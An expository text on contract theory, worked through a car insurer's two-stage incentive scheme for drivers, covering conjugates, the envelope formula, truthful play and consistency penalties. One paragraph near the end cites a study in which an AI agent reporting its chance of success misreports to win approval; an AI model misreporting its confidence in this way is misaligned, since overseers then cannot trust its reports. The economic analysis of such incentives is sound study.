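Each level of care gives a straight line in u with slope equal to that level, and φ*(u) is the value of the highest line at u. φ* has kinks at u = 1, where the agent is indifferent between care 0 and care 1, and at u = 2, where he is indifferent between care 1 and care 2. Between the kinks his choice does not change.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) uses this picture for contracts that pay the agent a fixed share of the reward he produces. The best share for the principal is always at a switching point, so she needs to check only those. If each unit of care is worth 4 to the insurer, she keeps 3 at an incentive of 1 and 4 at an incentive of 2. At 1.5 she gets the same care as at 1 but keeps only 2.5. The calculation assumes that an indifferent driver does what the insurer prefers. *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (2025) makes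 the same standard assumption in a model where the agent's type is his cost per unit of effort, as the driver's is.

A driver with type θ switches to care 1 at an incentive of θ and to care 2 at 2θ. At an incentive of 5, a driver with θ = 2 takes care 2 and one with θ = 3 takes care 1, so the insurer can tell them apart. At 7 they both take care 2, so she cannot. Departing from the best response also no longer has a negligible effect on the driver's payoff. At an incentive of 5, a driver with θ = 3 loses least by departing to care 2, which lowers his payoff by 1.

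### Costs that are not convex

Now suppose care 1 costs 2, while care 0 and care 2 still cost 0 and 3. The payoffs at θ = 1 are 0, u − 2 and 2u − 3, so care 1 is never best. The driver switches directly from care 0 to care 2 at an incentive of 1.5, where both give him 0 and care 1 would give him −0.5.

The cost is no longer convex, because care 1 now costs more than the average of 0 and 3, the costs of care 0 and care 2. If the driver tossed a coin between care 0 and care 2, he would take care 1 on average at an average cost of 1.5. The conjugate of φ* is the *biconjugate* φ**, the largest convex function that is nowhere above φ. It equals φ at care 0 and care 2, but at care 1 it is 1.5 instead of 2. So nobody can recover the true cost of care 1 from the driver's responses to different incentives, which would be the same whether it cost 1.5 or 100.

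If the insurer sees the driver's care, she can still get care 1 by paying 2 for that level and nothing for the others. If she sees only his claims, whether she can get care 1 depends on how care affects them. According to *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), a contract can induce an action exactly when no mix of the other actions gives the same distribution of outcomes at a lower cost. Suppose that care 0, 1 and 2 give a clean record with probability 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A coin toss between care 0 and care 2 also gives 0.6, at a lower cost, so no contract can induce care 1. If care 1 gave a clean record with probability 0.65, any bonus between about 13.3 and 20 would induce it.

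A similar gap can arise when an agent continuously controls both the trend and the volatility of some output, as in the models in *Forcing and duality-corrected contracts for volatility control* (Chiusolo, Hubert and colleagues, 2026). The principal cannot see the agent's actions but can measure the volatility. In 2018 Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi proposed a general form of contract that, among other things, pays the agent at a rate per unit of volatility. This form may not be optimal if F, roughly the best the agent can do at each level of volatility, differs from its biconjugate F**. The problem does not arise in most examples in the literature.

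Chiusolo and colleagues offer two repairs. A "forcing" contract penalises departures from a target volatility, much as the insurer could pay the driver only for care 1. A "duality-corrected" contract adds the gap F** − F to the original payment. The driver would get an incentive of 1.5, plus an extra 0.5 for care of exactly 1. All three levels of care then give him a net payoff of 0, so he is willing to take care 1 if the insurer recommends it. Chiusolo and colleagues prove that contracts of their general form let the principal do as well as if she could dictate the volatility.

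The seller also does not need non-convex prices. *Non-Linear Pricing Restores Tractability for a Data Seller* (2026) proves that she loses no revenue by replacing her price schedule with its convex hull, the largest convex function that is nowhere above it.

### The payoff as a function of the type

The insurer usually knows the incentive and not the type, so it is useful to hold the contract fixed and vary θ. Let T be the payment in one line of a menu and let Q be the effort cost φ(a) before θ scales it. In a contract with several stages, T and Q are totals over all the stages. A driver who picks the best line gets

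V(θ) = max (T − θQ),

where the maximum runs over the menu. Each line of the menu gives a straight line in θ with slope −Q, and V follows whichever is highest. So V is convex in θ for the same reason that φ* is convex in u, and its slope at θ is −Q for the line that this type picks.

The cheapest contract for care 3 and care 2 paid 11 and 6, and drivers could refuse it. Its effort costs are 4.5 and 2, so

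V(θ) = max(11 − 4.5θ, 6 − 2θ, 0).

The kinks are at the two types, θ = 2 and θ = 3. A driver with θ = 2 is indifferent between the two payments, and one with θ = 3 is indifferent between signing and refusing.

### Which efforts can a principal ask for?

Suppose the principal wants each type θ to bear an effort cost of Q(θ). We can use the convexity of V to tell whether any payments would make honest reporting a best choice. A *subgradient* of V at θ is the slope of a line that touches V at θ and never rises above it. At a smooth point the only subgradient is the slope of V, and at a kink there is a range of subgradients. In the menu above, the subgradients at θ = 2 run from −4.5 to −2.

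Jean-Charles Rochet proved in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) that, for payoffs of the form T − θQ, suitable payments exist exactly when there is a convex function V such that −Q(θ) is a subgradient of V at every θ.

The proof is short in this case, and Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, give it in a more general form. If honesty is a best choice, type θ does at least as well with his own line as with the line for θ′:

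V(θ) ≥ T(θ′) − θQ(θ′) = V(θ′) − Q(θ′)(θ − θ′).

The right side is a straight line in θ with slope −Q(θ′) that touches V at θ′. The inequality means the line never rises above V, so −Q(θ′) is a subgradient of V at θ′. Conversely, if the principal starts with a convex V that has these subgradients, she can set T(θ) = V(θ) + θQ(θ). The same inequality then guarantees that nobody gains by lying.

When θ is a single number, this condition reduces to a simple test. The slope of a convex function never falls as θ rises, and the slope here is −Q(θ), so Q(θ) must never rise with θ. In other words, drivers who find care harder must not have to take more of it than drivers who find it easier.

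Suppose the insurer wants care 2 from θ = 2 and care 3 from θ = 3, perhaps because careless drivers cause more damage. The extra care adds 2.5 to the effort cost. A driver with θ = 3 will accept it only if it pays at least 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 more, and a driver with θ = 2 will decline it only if it pays at most 2 × 2.5 = 5 more. No payment satisfies both conditions. The insurer who valued each extra unit of care less does not have this problem, even though she gives θ = 3 the higher incentive, because the test applies to care and she wants care 3 from θ = 3 and care 4 from θ = 2.

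If the type consists of several numbers, the test is harder to pass. A driver might, for example, have separate effort costs for night driving and low speeds. The principal could then find payments for each pair of types that stop those two from swapping, but no single set of payments that works for all types. Rochet's general condition, *cyclical monotonicity*, requires that when each type in any cycle takes the place of the next, the total gain before payments is at most zero. In smooth cases, symmetry must also hold, meaning that the effect of the night-driving part of the type on the effort for speed equals the effect of the speed part on the effort for night driving.

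In *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, Rochet (2024) writes that the condition extends a theorem by Tyrrell Rockafellar. The 1987 version holds for any preferences, as long as payoffs are linear in money.

### The envelope formula

Honesty also determines how much each type gets. For two types with θ < θ′, combining the two conditions for honesty gives

(θ′ − θ)Q(θ′) ≤ V(θ) − V(θ′) ≤ (θ′ − θ)Q(θ).

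If the driver with θ = 2 takes care 3 and the driver with θ = 3 takes care 2, the first driver's payoff must exceed the second's by between 2 and 4.5. The cheapest contract sets this difference at 2, which is the information rent of the driver with θ = 2. Under the single incentive of 6, the difference was 3.

As θ′ approaches θ, the two bounds close in on each other wherever Q has no jump, and the slope of V at θ has to be −Q(θ). If every type between θ and some highest type θ̄ is possible, adding up these slopes gives the *envelope formula*:

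V(θ) = V(θ̄) + ∫ Q(s) ds, with s running from θ to θ̄.

Under the incentive of 6, each type s takes care 6/s, so Q(s) = 18/s². The integral of Q from 2 to 3 is 18 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 3, which matches.

The formula and T(θ) = θQ(θ) + V(θ) together determine the payments. If two contracts get the same effort from every type and leave the highest type equally well off, they cost the principal the same, so she only has to choose Q and V(θ̄). If she asks for more effort from one type, she must also pay more to every type with a lower θ. For example, getting care 2.5 from θ = 3 would raise the smallest possible rent for θ = 2 from 2 to 3.125.

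*Contracting for Information* (2026) uses the version for finitely many types. In its model, a principal pays someone to run experiments without knowing how costly they are for that person. Under the best contract, each type's rent exceeds that of the next costlier type by the difference in their θ times the costlier type's effort cost. For the two drivers, this is (3 − 2) × 2 = 2.

Older proofs of the envelope formula assumed that the set of choices was convex or had some other convenient structure, which a menu with three lines lacks. Milgrom and Segal (2002) showed in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* that, without this assumption, the formula still holds wherever V has a slope. Sinander (2022) proved in *The Converse Envelope Theorem* that the formula is equivalent to a first-order condition, meaning that no small lie brings a first-order gain. He used this to extend the monotonicity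 test to much more general outcomes and preferences.

In recent work, the principal often chooses the function V itself. Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, describe the contracts available to her as the convex functions that lie between two boundaries and have slopes within given limits. The lower boundary can represent what each type could get elsewhere, such as a rival insurer's offer that suits careful drivers best. A seller of a single good normally does best by posting one price, but Augias and Uhe show that this may not hold when buyers' outside options depend on their type.

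### Forecasts and payoffs that are not linear in money

The same mathematics applies to paying people for forecasts. Suppose the insurer asks an actuary for the probability that a driver will make a claim. If the actuary answers r, she pays him 1 − (1 − r)² if there is a claim and 1 − r² if there is not. If he believes the probability is p, he expects 1 − p + 2pr − r², which is highest at r = p. Any other answer loses him (r − p)² on average, which is again a Bregman divergence. A payment rule under which the honest forecast is best is a *proper scoring rule*. Frongillo and Kash derive all such rules from the theorem that characterises honest mechanisms, with the forecaster's belief as his type. They trace the study of eliciting averages this way to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1971.

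Rochet's result and the payments from the envelope formula assume that payoffs are linear in money. This is reasonable for a small discount but not for large sums, since a poor driver may value an extra $1,000 more than a rich one. *The Implementation Duality* (Nöldeke and Samuelson, 2018) replaces the conjugate with a more general pairing between the agent's payoffs and the principal's price list, in which each still determines the other. If θ is a single number and the types rank the options consistently, the monotonicity test still applies unchanged.

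When payoffs are linear in money, adding $10 to every line of a menu does not affect anyone's choice, so the insurer can lower all her payments together until some type is only just willing to sign. Without linearity, a driver who is $10 poorer may prefer a different line, so lowering the payments can change how much care he takes. Nöldeke and Samuelson give an example in which the principal's best contract leaves every type strictly better off than if he had refused it.

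## When the first action sets the second-stage incentive

Dahleh and colleagues study a contract in which the insurer never asks for the driver's type and the trial determines the later incentive.

1. The insurer sets the trial incentive u₁ and publishes a schedule u₂, which gives the later incentive for every level of care she might see in the trial.
2. The driver chooses his trial care a₁, and the insurer sees it.
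3. The incentive u₂(a₁) takes effect, and the driver chooses his later care a₂.

The insurer commits to the whole schedule at the start, so the driver can work out what extra care during the trial will bring him later. A schedule that varies with a₁ is a *reactive incentive*. The schedule does not depend on a₂, either because the insurer cannot see the driver's actions after the trial or because she must set the incentive before the second stage begins.

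### The payoff over both stages

Once the trial is over, nothing the driver does can change his incentive, so he takes his best response to it. By the conjugate formula, that gives a driver of type θ a second-stage payoff of θφ*(u₂(a₁)/θ). Adding the trial gives his total payoff as a function of a₁ alone:

V(a₁) = u₁a₁ − θφ(a₁) + θφ*(u₂(a₁)/θ).

Omar's total of 28.5, for example, is 18 − 13.5 + 24.

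As before, φ(a) = a²/2 and u₁ = 6. The schedule is u₂(a) = a, so a driver's later incentive equals the care he showed. A driver with θ = 2 has the following payoffs.

| Trial care | Trial payoff | Later incentive | Later payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 2.25 | 11.25 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 6.25 | 11.25 |

His myopic best response is a care level of 3, but he does best with 4. An insurer who infers his type by dividing the incentive by the care she sees will take him for a driver with θ = 6/4 = 1.5.

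Dahleh and colleagues say that a schedule *induces truthful play* if, for every type, V is highest at the myopic best response to u₁. The schedule u₂(a) = a does not induce truthful play. By their theorem, if θ can be any positive number, neither does any other schedule that depends on the level of care.

### Why a small exaggeration pays

A constant schedule passes because, if the later incentive is the same whatever the driver does, only the trial payoff depends on a₁, and his myopic best response maximises that payoff.

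To see why other schedules fail, suppose the driver takes slightly more care than his myopic best response, a₁ + ε instead of a₁. His later incentive rises by about u₂′(a₁)ε, where u₂′ is the slope of the schedule. He collects the higher incentive on every unit of later care, so his gain is about

a₂ · u₂′(a₁) · ε.

His loss in the trial is θ times the Bregman divergence, or θε²/2 when φ(a) = a²/2. Halving ε cuts the gain by half and the loss by three quarters. So if the schedule slopes upwards at a₁, a small enough exaggeration leaves him better off.

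With u₂(a) = a, a driver with θ = 2 who takes care 3.1 instead of 3 loses 0.01 in the trial and gains about 0.15 afterwards. To remove this incentive, the schedule has to be flat at care 3. Since θ can be any positive number, each level of care is some driver's myopic best response, so the schedule has to be flat everywhere.

A downward-sloping schedule fails in the same way, except that drivers now take too little care. The insurer with ρ(a) = 24a − a², for whom each extra unit of care was worth less than the last, wanted an incentive of 8 for θ = 2 and 9 for θ = 3. If everyone plays truthfully, the schedule u₂(a) = 72/(a + 6) gives each type the incentive the insurer wants for it. But under this schedule a driver with θ = 2 gets 25 in total if he takes care 3 and 28.25 if he takes care 2, so he has a reason to look like a worse driver than he is.

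This argument assumes that the schedule has a slope. Dahleh and colleagues first show that it cannot jump. If it did, a driver whose myopic best response lay just below the jump could cross it with almost no loss, and the gain would not shrink with the distance to the jump.

If the insurer knows that θ lies between 2 and 3, the schedule has to be flat only between care levels 2 and 3. It can change well outside that range, but no driver who plays truthfully will choose a care level there.

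### How much depends on the assumptions

A reactive schedule still fails if the driver is impatient. A driver who gives the second stage half the weight of the trial gains half as much from a small exaggeration ε, but that gain shrinks in proportion to ε while the loss shrinks in proportion to ε², so a small enough exaggeration is still worthwhile.

The smoothness of the cost matters much more. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, study a designer who allocates prizes, such as school places, by a score that applicants can falsify at a cost. Nobody falsifies if the chance of a prize never rises between two scores by more than it costs to fake the higher one. If the cost is the square of the exaggeration, a small exaggeration costs almost nothing, and the best falsification-proof rule gives a prize to everyone or to nobody, depending on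 whether the average applicant deserves one. If each point of exaggeration costs the same, the chance of a prize can rise with the score.

The same is true of drivers. Suppose that a driver dislikes acting out of character, and each unit of care beyond his myopic best response lowers his payoff by an extra 1.5. In the example, a small exaggeration gains a driver of type θ about 6/θ² per unit, which is at most 1.5 when θ is 2 or more. So u₂(a) = a would induce truthful play from all these drivers. The 30% improvement that Jin and Vasserman measured during the trial suggests that any such dislike among real drivers is not strong enough to stop them from exaggerating.

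The constant schedule may also cost the insurer little. If each unit of care is worth 24 to her, she wants an incentive of 12 for every type anyway. With ρ(a) = 24a − a² and one driver of each type, incentives of 8 and 9 would leave her 84 in the second stage, and the best single incentive, about 8.4, would leave her 83.7. Dahleh and colleagues' result seriously limits the insurer only when she wants to give drivers very different incentives.

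### Two types and one step

The argument about small exaggerations works only if the driver can get a slightly higher later incentive by taking slightly more care. If there are only two types, the insurer can publish a schedule with a single step, and a driver who wants the higher incentive has to raise his care all the way to the step.

With θ = 2 and θ = 3, she can put the step at care 3, the myopic best response of the better driver. He has no reason to change his behaviour, since he already gets the higher incentive. A driver with θ = 3 has to move from care 2 to care 3, which costs him 1.5. Let the later incentive be h after care of 3 or more and l otherwise. Reaching the step gains him (h² − l²)/6 in the second stage, so he stays at care 2 if

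h² − l² ≤ 9.

Incentives of 5 and 4 just satisfy this condition, since 25 − 16 = 9. A driver with θ = 3 gets about 8.67 whether he takes care 2 or care 3 in the trial. Truthful play is a best choice for him, though not the only one.

The schedule that pays 12 after care of 3 and 6 otherwise is far too steep, because the difference in squares is 144 − 36 = 108 and the limit is 9. If the lower incentive is 6, the insurer can offer at most about 6.7 to those who show care of 3, so Omar still gained from pretending when the higher incentive was only 7. Because the limit applies to the difference in squares, the largest allowed increase shrinks as the incentives rise. The insurer can go from 4 to 5, but from 12 only to about 12.4.

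Dahleh and colleagues prove the general version of this condition for any convex cost and note that the step should be as far as possible from the worse driver's myopic best response without passing the better driver's. If the insurer put the step at care 2.5, the limit would fall from 9 to 2.25, because the driver with θ = 3 would have to exaggerate only half as much.

She can also make room for a larger step by raising the trial incentive, which spreads the two drivers' myopic best responses further apart. Doubling u₁ to 12 raises the limit from 9 to 36. Or she can make the second stage count for less. If it counts w times as much as the trial, the limit is 9/w, so with w = 3 the highest incentive she can pair with 4 is about 4.4. The limit is therefore tighter in programmes like the one that Jin and Vasserman studied, in which the discount outlasts the trial.

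### From two types to a continuum

A step is possible with two types, but no variation is possible with a continuum. These results are consistent because the permitted step shrinks with the square of the gap between neighbouring types.

With φ(a) = a²/2, consider neighbouring types θ and θ + g. Their myopic best responses are u₁/θ and u₁/(θ + g), and the same calculation as before gives the condition

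h² − l² ≤ u₁²g²/θ².

For θ = 2, g = 1 and u₁ = 6, the right side is 9. Now suppose there are more types, equally spaced between 2 and 3, and the insurer puts a step at each type's myopic best response. If no driver gains by climbing one step, none gains by climbing several. The table gives the most the insurer can vary the later incentive in total if the driver with θ = 3 gets 4.

| Number of types from 2 to 3 | Largest total rise in u₂² | Incentive for θ = 2 |
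|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.69 | 4.44 |
| 11 | 0.63 | 4.08 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 4.01 |

With n gaps, each step adds at most 9/n² to the square of the incentive, so all n steps add at most 9/n. If every θ between 2 and 3 is possible, this bound holds for every n, so the total rise must be zero. The same reasoning applies to falling schedules. This proves the constant-incentive result for quadratic costs without assuming that the schedule is differentiable or even continuous.

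The two-type result holds only if the insurer is sure that no driver's type falls between the two. Under the schedule with incentives of 5 and 4, a driver with θ = 2.1 has a myopic best response of about 2.86. By moving up to 3, he loses about 0.02 and gains about 2.14, a hundred times as much. Every driver with θ between 2 and 3 will show care of exactly 3, so the insurer will not be able to tell them apart. Because drivers vary continuously, I would not expect discount tiers to bring out truthful play in practice, however small the steps.

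### What the insurer can learn from exaggeration

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) prove in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* that, with one driver, the revelation principle holds for any number of contract stages. Dahleh and colleagues do not discuss the principle, but their result is compatible with it, even though it may look like a counterexample. The calculations below show this. They are not in Dahleh and colleagues' paper, but they use only its payoff formula.

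Return to the schedule u₂(a) = a. The total payoff of a driver of type θ is

V(a) = 6a − θa²/2 + a²/(2θ),

and if θ is above 1 this is highest at

a = 6θ/(θ² − 1).

(At θ = 1 or below, the payoff rises without limit, and the driver has no best choice.) The formula gives more care than the myopic best response 6/θ for every type, but it is strictly decreasing in θ. No two types show the same care, so an insurer who expects the exaggeration can undo it. Solving for θ gives

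θ = (3 + √(9 + a²))/a.

| True θ | Myopic best response | Care he shows | θ if she expects truthful play | θ if she expects exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 7.2 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 4.8 | 5 |

The direct mechanism follows from the same numbers. The insurer asks for θ on the first day. A driver who answers "2" must take a care level of 4 in the trial, receives 24 for it, and faces an incentive of 4 afterwards. A driver who answers "3" must take a care level of 2.25, receives 13.5, and faces an incentive of 2.25. A driver with θ = 2 has a net payoff of 12 if he is honest and about 9.7 if he answers "3". A driver with θ = 3 has a net payoff of 6.75 if he is honest and about 2.7 if he answers "2". Both therefore report honestly, then exaggerate in the trial as the insurer instructed.

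The exaggeration acts as a payment here. A driver gets a better later incentive by putting up with more inconvenience in the trial, which isn't worthwhile for drivers who find care harder. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) makes this connection exact for a class of signalling games, in which people take costly actions to show their type. If the cost of the action is the product of one factor that depends on the action and another that depends on the type, the equilibrium is equivalent to a mechanism in which each type picks an allocation and pays for it.

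The insurer can infer drivers' types from the trial only because drivers differ in a single number. Frankel and Kartik (2019) distinguish two cases in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. If a small increase in the observable action is always easier for higher types, there is an equilibrium in which the designer learns every type exactly. If people also differ in how willing or able they are to game the measure, she can no longer tell a good type from a skilled manipulator.

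That problem arises once some drivers plan to leave the insurer after the trial. A driver with θ = 2 who is leaving ignores the later incentive and shows care of 3. A driver with θ of about 2.41 who is staying also shows care of 3, because he exaggerates. The insurer sees the same score from both.

Frankel and Kartik's remedy for this is milder than a constant schedule. Their designer wants her decision to match each person's underlying quality and chooses among rules that are linear in the data. She could keep adjusting her rule until it fits the data people generate in response to it, but they show that she does better by committing to a somewhat less sensitive rule. In their illustration, the rule that fits its own data has a sensitivity of 0.7 and the best rule has, say, 0.6. Making the rule slightly less sensitive reduces manipulation at once, while the loss from underusing the data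 is at first negligible. The designer accepts the remaining manipulation because she wants accuracy, not truthful play.

### Changing the trial payment

The insurer can also get truthful play from a reactive schedule if she may change how she pays for the trial. The steep schedule sets an incentive of 12 after care of 3 and 6 otherwise. Under it, a driver with θ = 3 gains 16.5 by pretending. A driver with θ = 2 gets 45 in total from care of 3 and at most about 18 from less care. If the insurer charges a fee between 16.5 and 27 to anyone who shows care of 3 or more, the θ = 2 driver will pay it and the θ = 3 driver will not. Both then play truthfully, though the θ = 2 driver's later incentive is twice the other's.

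With a continuum of types the fee has to grow gradually with care. For the schedule u₂(a) = a, the insurer replaces the trial payment 6a by

6a − a³/18.

A driver of type θ then has the total payoff 6a − a³/18 − θa²/2 + a²/(2θ), and its slope factors neatly:

V′(a) = (6 − θa)(1 + a/(6θ)).

The second factor is always positive, so the payoff rises until a = 6/θ and falls after it. The myopic best response is therefore the best choice for every positive θ. For θ = 2, the payoffs are as follows.

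| Trial care | Total payoff with trial payment 6a | Total payoff with trial payment 6a − a³/18 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8.56 |
| 3 | 11.25 | 9.75 |
| 4 | 12 | 8.44 |
| 5 | 11.25 | 4.31 |

The corrected payment peaks at care 6 and is negative above about 10.4, so a driver with θ below about 0.58 would pay the insurer during his trial. He would still agree to this because his later incentive would be very high.

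The correction works for other schedules and costs too. Let a₂(s) be the later care of the type whose myopic best response in the trial is s. The insurer pays

u₁a − ∫ a₂(s)u₂′(s) ds, with s running from 0 to a.

The integrand is the gain from a small exaggeration, which the insurer now takes back at each level of care. For u₂(s) = s and quadratic costs, a₂(s) = s²/6, and the integral is a³/18. The slope of the driver's total payoff becomes

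V′(a) = [u₁ − θφ′(a)] + u₂′(a)[a_θ(u₂(a)) − a₂(a)].

At any level of care below his myopic best response, the first bracket is positive because more care would raise his trial payoff. The second is also positive, because that level of care belongs to a type with a higher θ, who would take less later care than he would at the same incentive. Above his myopic best response, both brackets are negative. So if u₂ never falls as care rises, truthful play is a best choice for every type.

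The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the result can still hold when the schedule falls gently. Suppose the insurer who wanted the schedule 72/(a + 6) faces only drivers with θ between 2 and 3, and turns away anyone whose trial care is not between 2 and 3. The correction is then a bonus that rises from 0 at care 2 to 3.5 at care 3. A driver with θ = 2 gets 28.5 from care 3 and 28.25 from care 2, while one with θ = 3 gets about 18.7 from care 3 and 19.5 from care 2. Each type plays truthfully and gets the later incentive the insurer wants for him. If much lower values of θ were possible, the same schedule would be too steep for the correction to work.

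For all of this, the insurer only needs to know φ and the range of types, and to be free to choose the trial payment. She does not need to see what the driver does after the trial.

### Which assumptions gave way

The proof of the revelation principle assumes free reports, but in the two-stage contract the driver's only message is his trial care, which inconveniences him and earns him money. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, show how to fit such messages into Myerson's framework for hidden actions. For example, an applicant for a university place makes a free report of his type and then submits a test score, which he can falsify at a cost. They treat the submission as an action that affects his payoff, not as a message. The revelation principle then holds, with the applicant reporting honestly and following a recommendation about which score to submit. The recommended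 score need not be his natural one, and in some of their cases the best mechanism requests a falsified score.

Truthful play also requires something different from an honest report, and the insurer may not want it. Suppose each unit of care is worth 24 to her and the schedule is u₂(a) = a. With the linear trial payment, a driver with θ = 2 exaggerates, taking care 4 and then 2, and she nets 144 − 32 = 112. With the corrected payment he plays truthfully, taking care 3 and then 1.5, and she nets 108 − 21 = 87. She has no reason to discourage the exaggeration, because she pays 6 for each extra unit of care in the trial and values it at 24.

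Finally, the proof lets the principal use any payment rule, but Dahleh and colleagues restrict her to paying u₁ for each unit of trial care. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, find the same pattern when an agent, such as an AI system, reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed. A scoring rule pays the agent for accuracy, and the principal uses the report to decide whether to let it act. With only the scoring rule and the approval decision, honest reporting is optimal only if the chance of approval is the same for every report. If the principal can also charge the agent exactly what approval is worth to the agent, honest reporting is possible even when approval depends on the report.

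Lovén and Tarkoma also show that the principal may not need the charge. In their running example, she wants to approve agents whose chance of success is at least 0.4. An agent whose true chance is 0.4 would lose exactly as much accuracy pay by reporting 0.7 as approval is worth, so the principal sets the bar at 0.7. Agents between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7, agents below 0.4 would lose too much by doing so, and she approves the right agents even though the middle group misreports. The car insurer has a harder problem because she wants to set a different incentive for each type, not just accept or reject. If she has to pay a flat rate in the trial and cannot see how people drive afterwards, she can either fix the later incentive in advance or plan for drivers who exaggerate.

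## Payments and penalties for consistent behaviour

Suppose the insurer leaves the device in the car after the trial, so that she sees the driver's later care a₂ as well as his trial care a₁. Dahleh and colleagues also study this case. The insurer sets the trial incentive u₁ and publishes the schedule u₂ as before, and she commits at the start to an *adjustment* π(a₁, a₂), a charge that the driver pays at the end of the second stage. A negative charge is a bonus. The total payoff of a driver of type θ is then

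u₁a₁ − θφ(a₁) + u₂(a₁)a₂ − θφ(a₂) − π(a₁, a₂).

### The consistency curve

A driver who plays truthfully sets θφ′(a₁) = u₁ in the trial and θφ′(a₂) = u₂(a₁) afterwards. Dividing the second equation by the first removes θ:

φ′(a₂)/φ′(a₁) = u₂(a₁)/u₁.

For each level of trial care, exactly one level of later care satisfies this equation. Dahleh and colleagues write that level as a₂ = c(a₁) and call the graph of c the *consistency curve*. The insurer can draw the curve without knowing anything about the individual driver.

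When φ(a) = a²/2, the curve is c(a₁) = a₁u₂(a₁)/u₁. With u₁ = 6 and the schedule u₂(a) = a, this becomes a₁²/6. A driver who shows care of 3 in the trial should take care of 1.5 later, and one who shows 2 should take about 0.67, because their incentives fall from 6 to 3 and 2 respectively. So the insurer cannot call a driver inconsistent just because he drives less carefully after the trial, and a driver who kept his care at 3 would be off the curve.

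### A charge along the curve

Dahleh and colleagues' Proposition 3 concerns an adjustment with two parts. A driver on the curve pays f(a₁), and a driver anywhere else pays an infinite penalty. According to the proposition, truthful play in both stages is a best choice for every type exactly when f has a certain slope. Their formula for the slope contains a function g that they do not define, but it works out if g(a) is u₂(a)c(a), the later reward of a driver on the curve. The condition is then

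f′(a) = (u₂c)′(a) − u₁ · (φ∘c)′(a)/φ′(a),

where (φ∘c)(a) = φ(c(a)) is the effort cost of the later care.

This simplifies a great deal. The first term is u₂′(a)c(a) + u₂(a)c′(a). The second is u₁φ′(c(a))c′(a)/φ′(a), which equals u₂(a)c′(a) by the equation of the curve. The two terms in c′ cancel, leaving

f′(a) = u₂′(a)c(a).

The right side is the gain from a small exaggeration, which the charge offsets. For u₂(a) = a, the charge has slope a²/6 and equals a³/18, the same amount that the corrected trial payment deducted when the insurer could not see the later driving.

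When u₂ never falls, the charge is therefore enough on its own, just as the corrected trial payment was. The driver's best response to the later incentive then lies on the curve anyway. The table shows the total payoff of a driver with θ = 2 under each combination.

| Trial care | Neither | Penalty off the curve only | Charge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8.89 | 8.56 | 8.44 |
| 3 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 9.75 | 9.75 |
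| 4 | 12 | 11.56 | 8.44 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 11.25 | 8.47 | 4.31 | 1.53 |

With the charge, his best choice is 3, which is also his myopic best response. Without it, he does better at 4 than at 3, even if the insurer punishes every mismatch.

### Lying consistently

Take the penalty without the charge. The driver with θ = 2 has to follow up any trial care a with later care a²/6, so his total payoff is

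6a − a² + a³/6 − a⁴/36.

This is highest at a trial care of about 3.63. He gains about 0.50 over truthful play, compared with 0.75 without a penalty. His later incentive is 3.63 and he takes care of about 2.20. The insurer divides incentive by care in each stage, gets 1.65 both times, and concludes that his θ is 1.65. Like Paul, he imitates a better driver in both stages, but to a lesser degree.

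Raising the penalty does not help, because he never pays it. He loses very little by keeping up a small lie, since his loss from taking slightly more later care than is best for him shrinks with the square of the exaggeration, as his loss in the trial does. With no charge, f′ is zero, so the simplified condition requires u₂′ to be zero too. Even with a penalty for inconsistency, the insurer's only truthful option is therefore a constant incentive, as it was before she could see the later driving.

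### A condition missing from Proposition 3

Dahleh and colleagues state their result for any schedule that has a slope everywhere. A short calculation shows that it needs one more condition. Suppose the driver stays on the curve and pays the charge. The slope of his total payoff in trial care is

V′(a) = [u₁ − θφ′(a)] · [1 + u₂(a)c′(a)/u₁].

The first bracket is positive below his myopic best response and negative above it. Truthful play is therefore best if the second bracket is positive. For a positive φ′(a), that bracket has the same sign as the slope of φ(a) + φ(c(a)), the total effort cost of a driver on the curve, so this cost has to rise with trial care.

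This is another form of the monotonicity test for menus, because an infinite penalty restricts the driver to choosing among pairs (a, c(a)), each with its own total payment.

A smooth schedule that falls from 12 after care of 2 to 2 after care of 3 violates the condition. A truthful driver with θ = 3 takes care 2 and then 4, for an effort cost of 2 + 8 = 10, while one with θ = 2 takes care 3 and then 1, for an effort cost of 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. The worse driver will do the extra 5 units of effort only for at least 15 more in payment, and the better driver will turn that offer down only if the extra payment is at most 10. No charge satisfies both requirements. The paper's proof replaces φ′ inside an integral with its smallest value, which is valid only if the later effort cost rises with trial care.

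Gently falling schedules pass, and for them the penalty off the curve is useful. The schedule 72/(a + 6) gives the insurer the incentives she wanted, 8 for θ = 2 and 9 for θ = 3. The charge is negative here, so the driver receives a bonus, which grows from 0 at no trial care to 8 at trial care of 3. A driver with θ = 2 gets 33 in total if he is truthful. If the insurer cannot see his later driving, he can take almost no care in the trial, face an incentive of nearly 12, and collect nearly 36. That is why she earlier had to turn away anyone whose trial care was outside the range from 2 to 3. If she can see his later driving, she can hold him to the curve c(a) = 12a/(a + 6), on which almost no care in the trial means almost no care later and almost no reward. Later care rises along this curve even though the incentive falls, so truthful play is best for every positive θ.

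### How large the penalty has to be

In Proposition 4, Dahleh and colleagues consider penalties that are zero on the curve and positive off it. Their conclusion that only an infinite penalty guarantees consistent behaviour is partly right.

Suppose a driver has shown some level of trial care, faces a later incentive u, and should take later care c. If he takes b instead, he gains

u(b − c) − θ[φ(b) − φ(c)]

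before any penalty, and the penalty has to be at least this large for every θ he might have.

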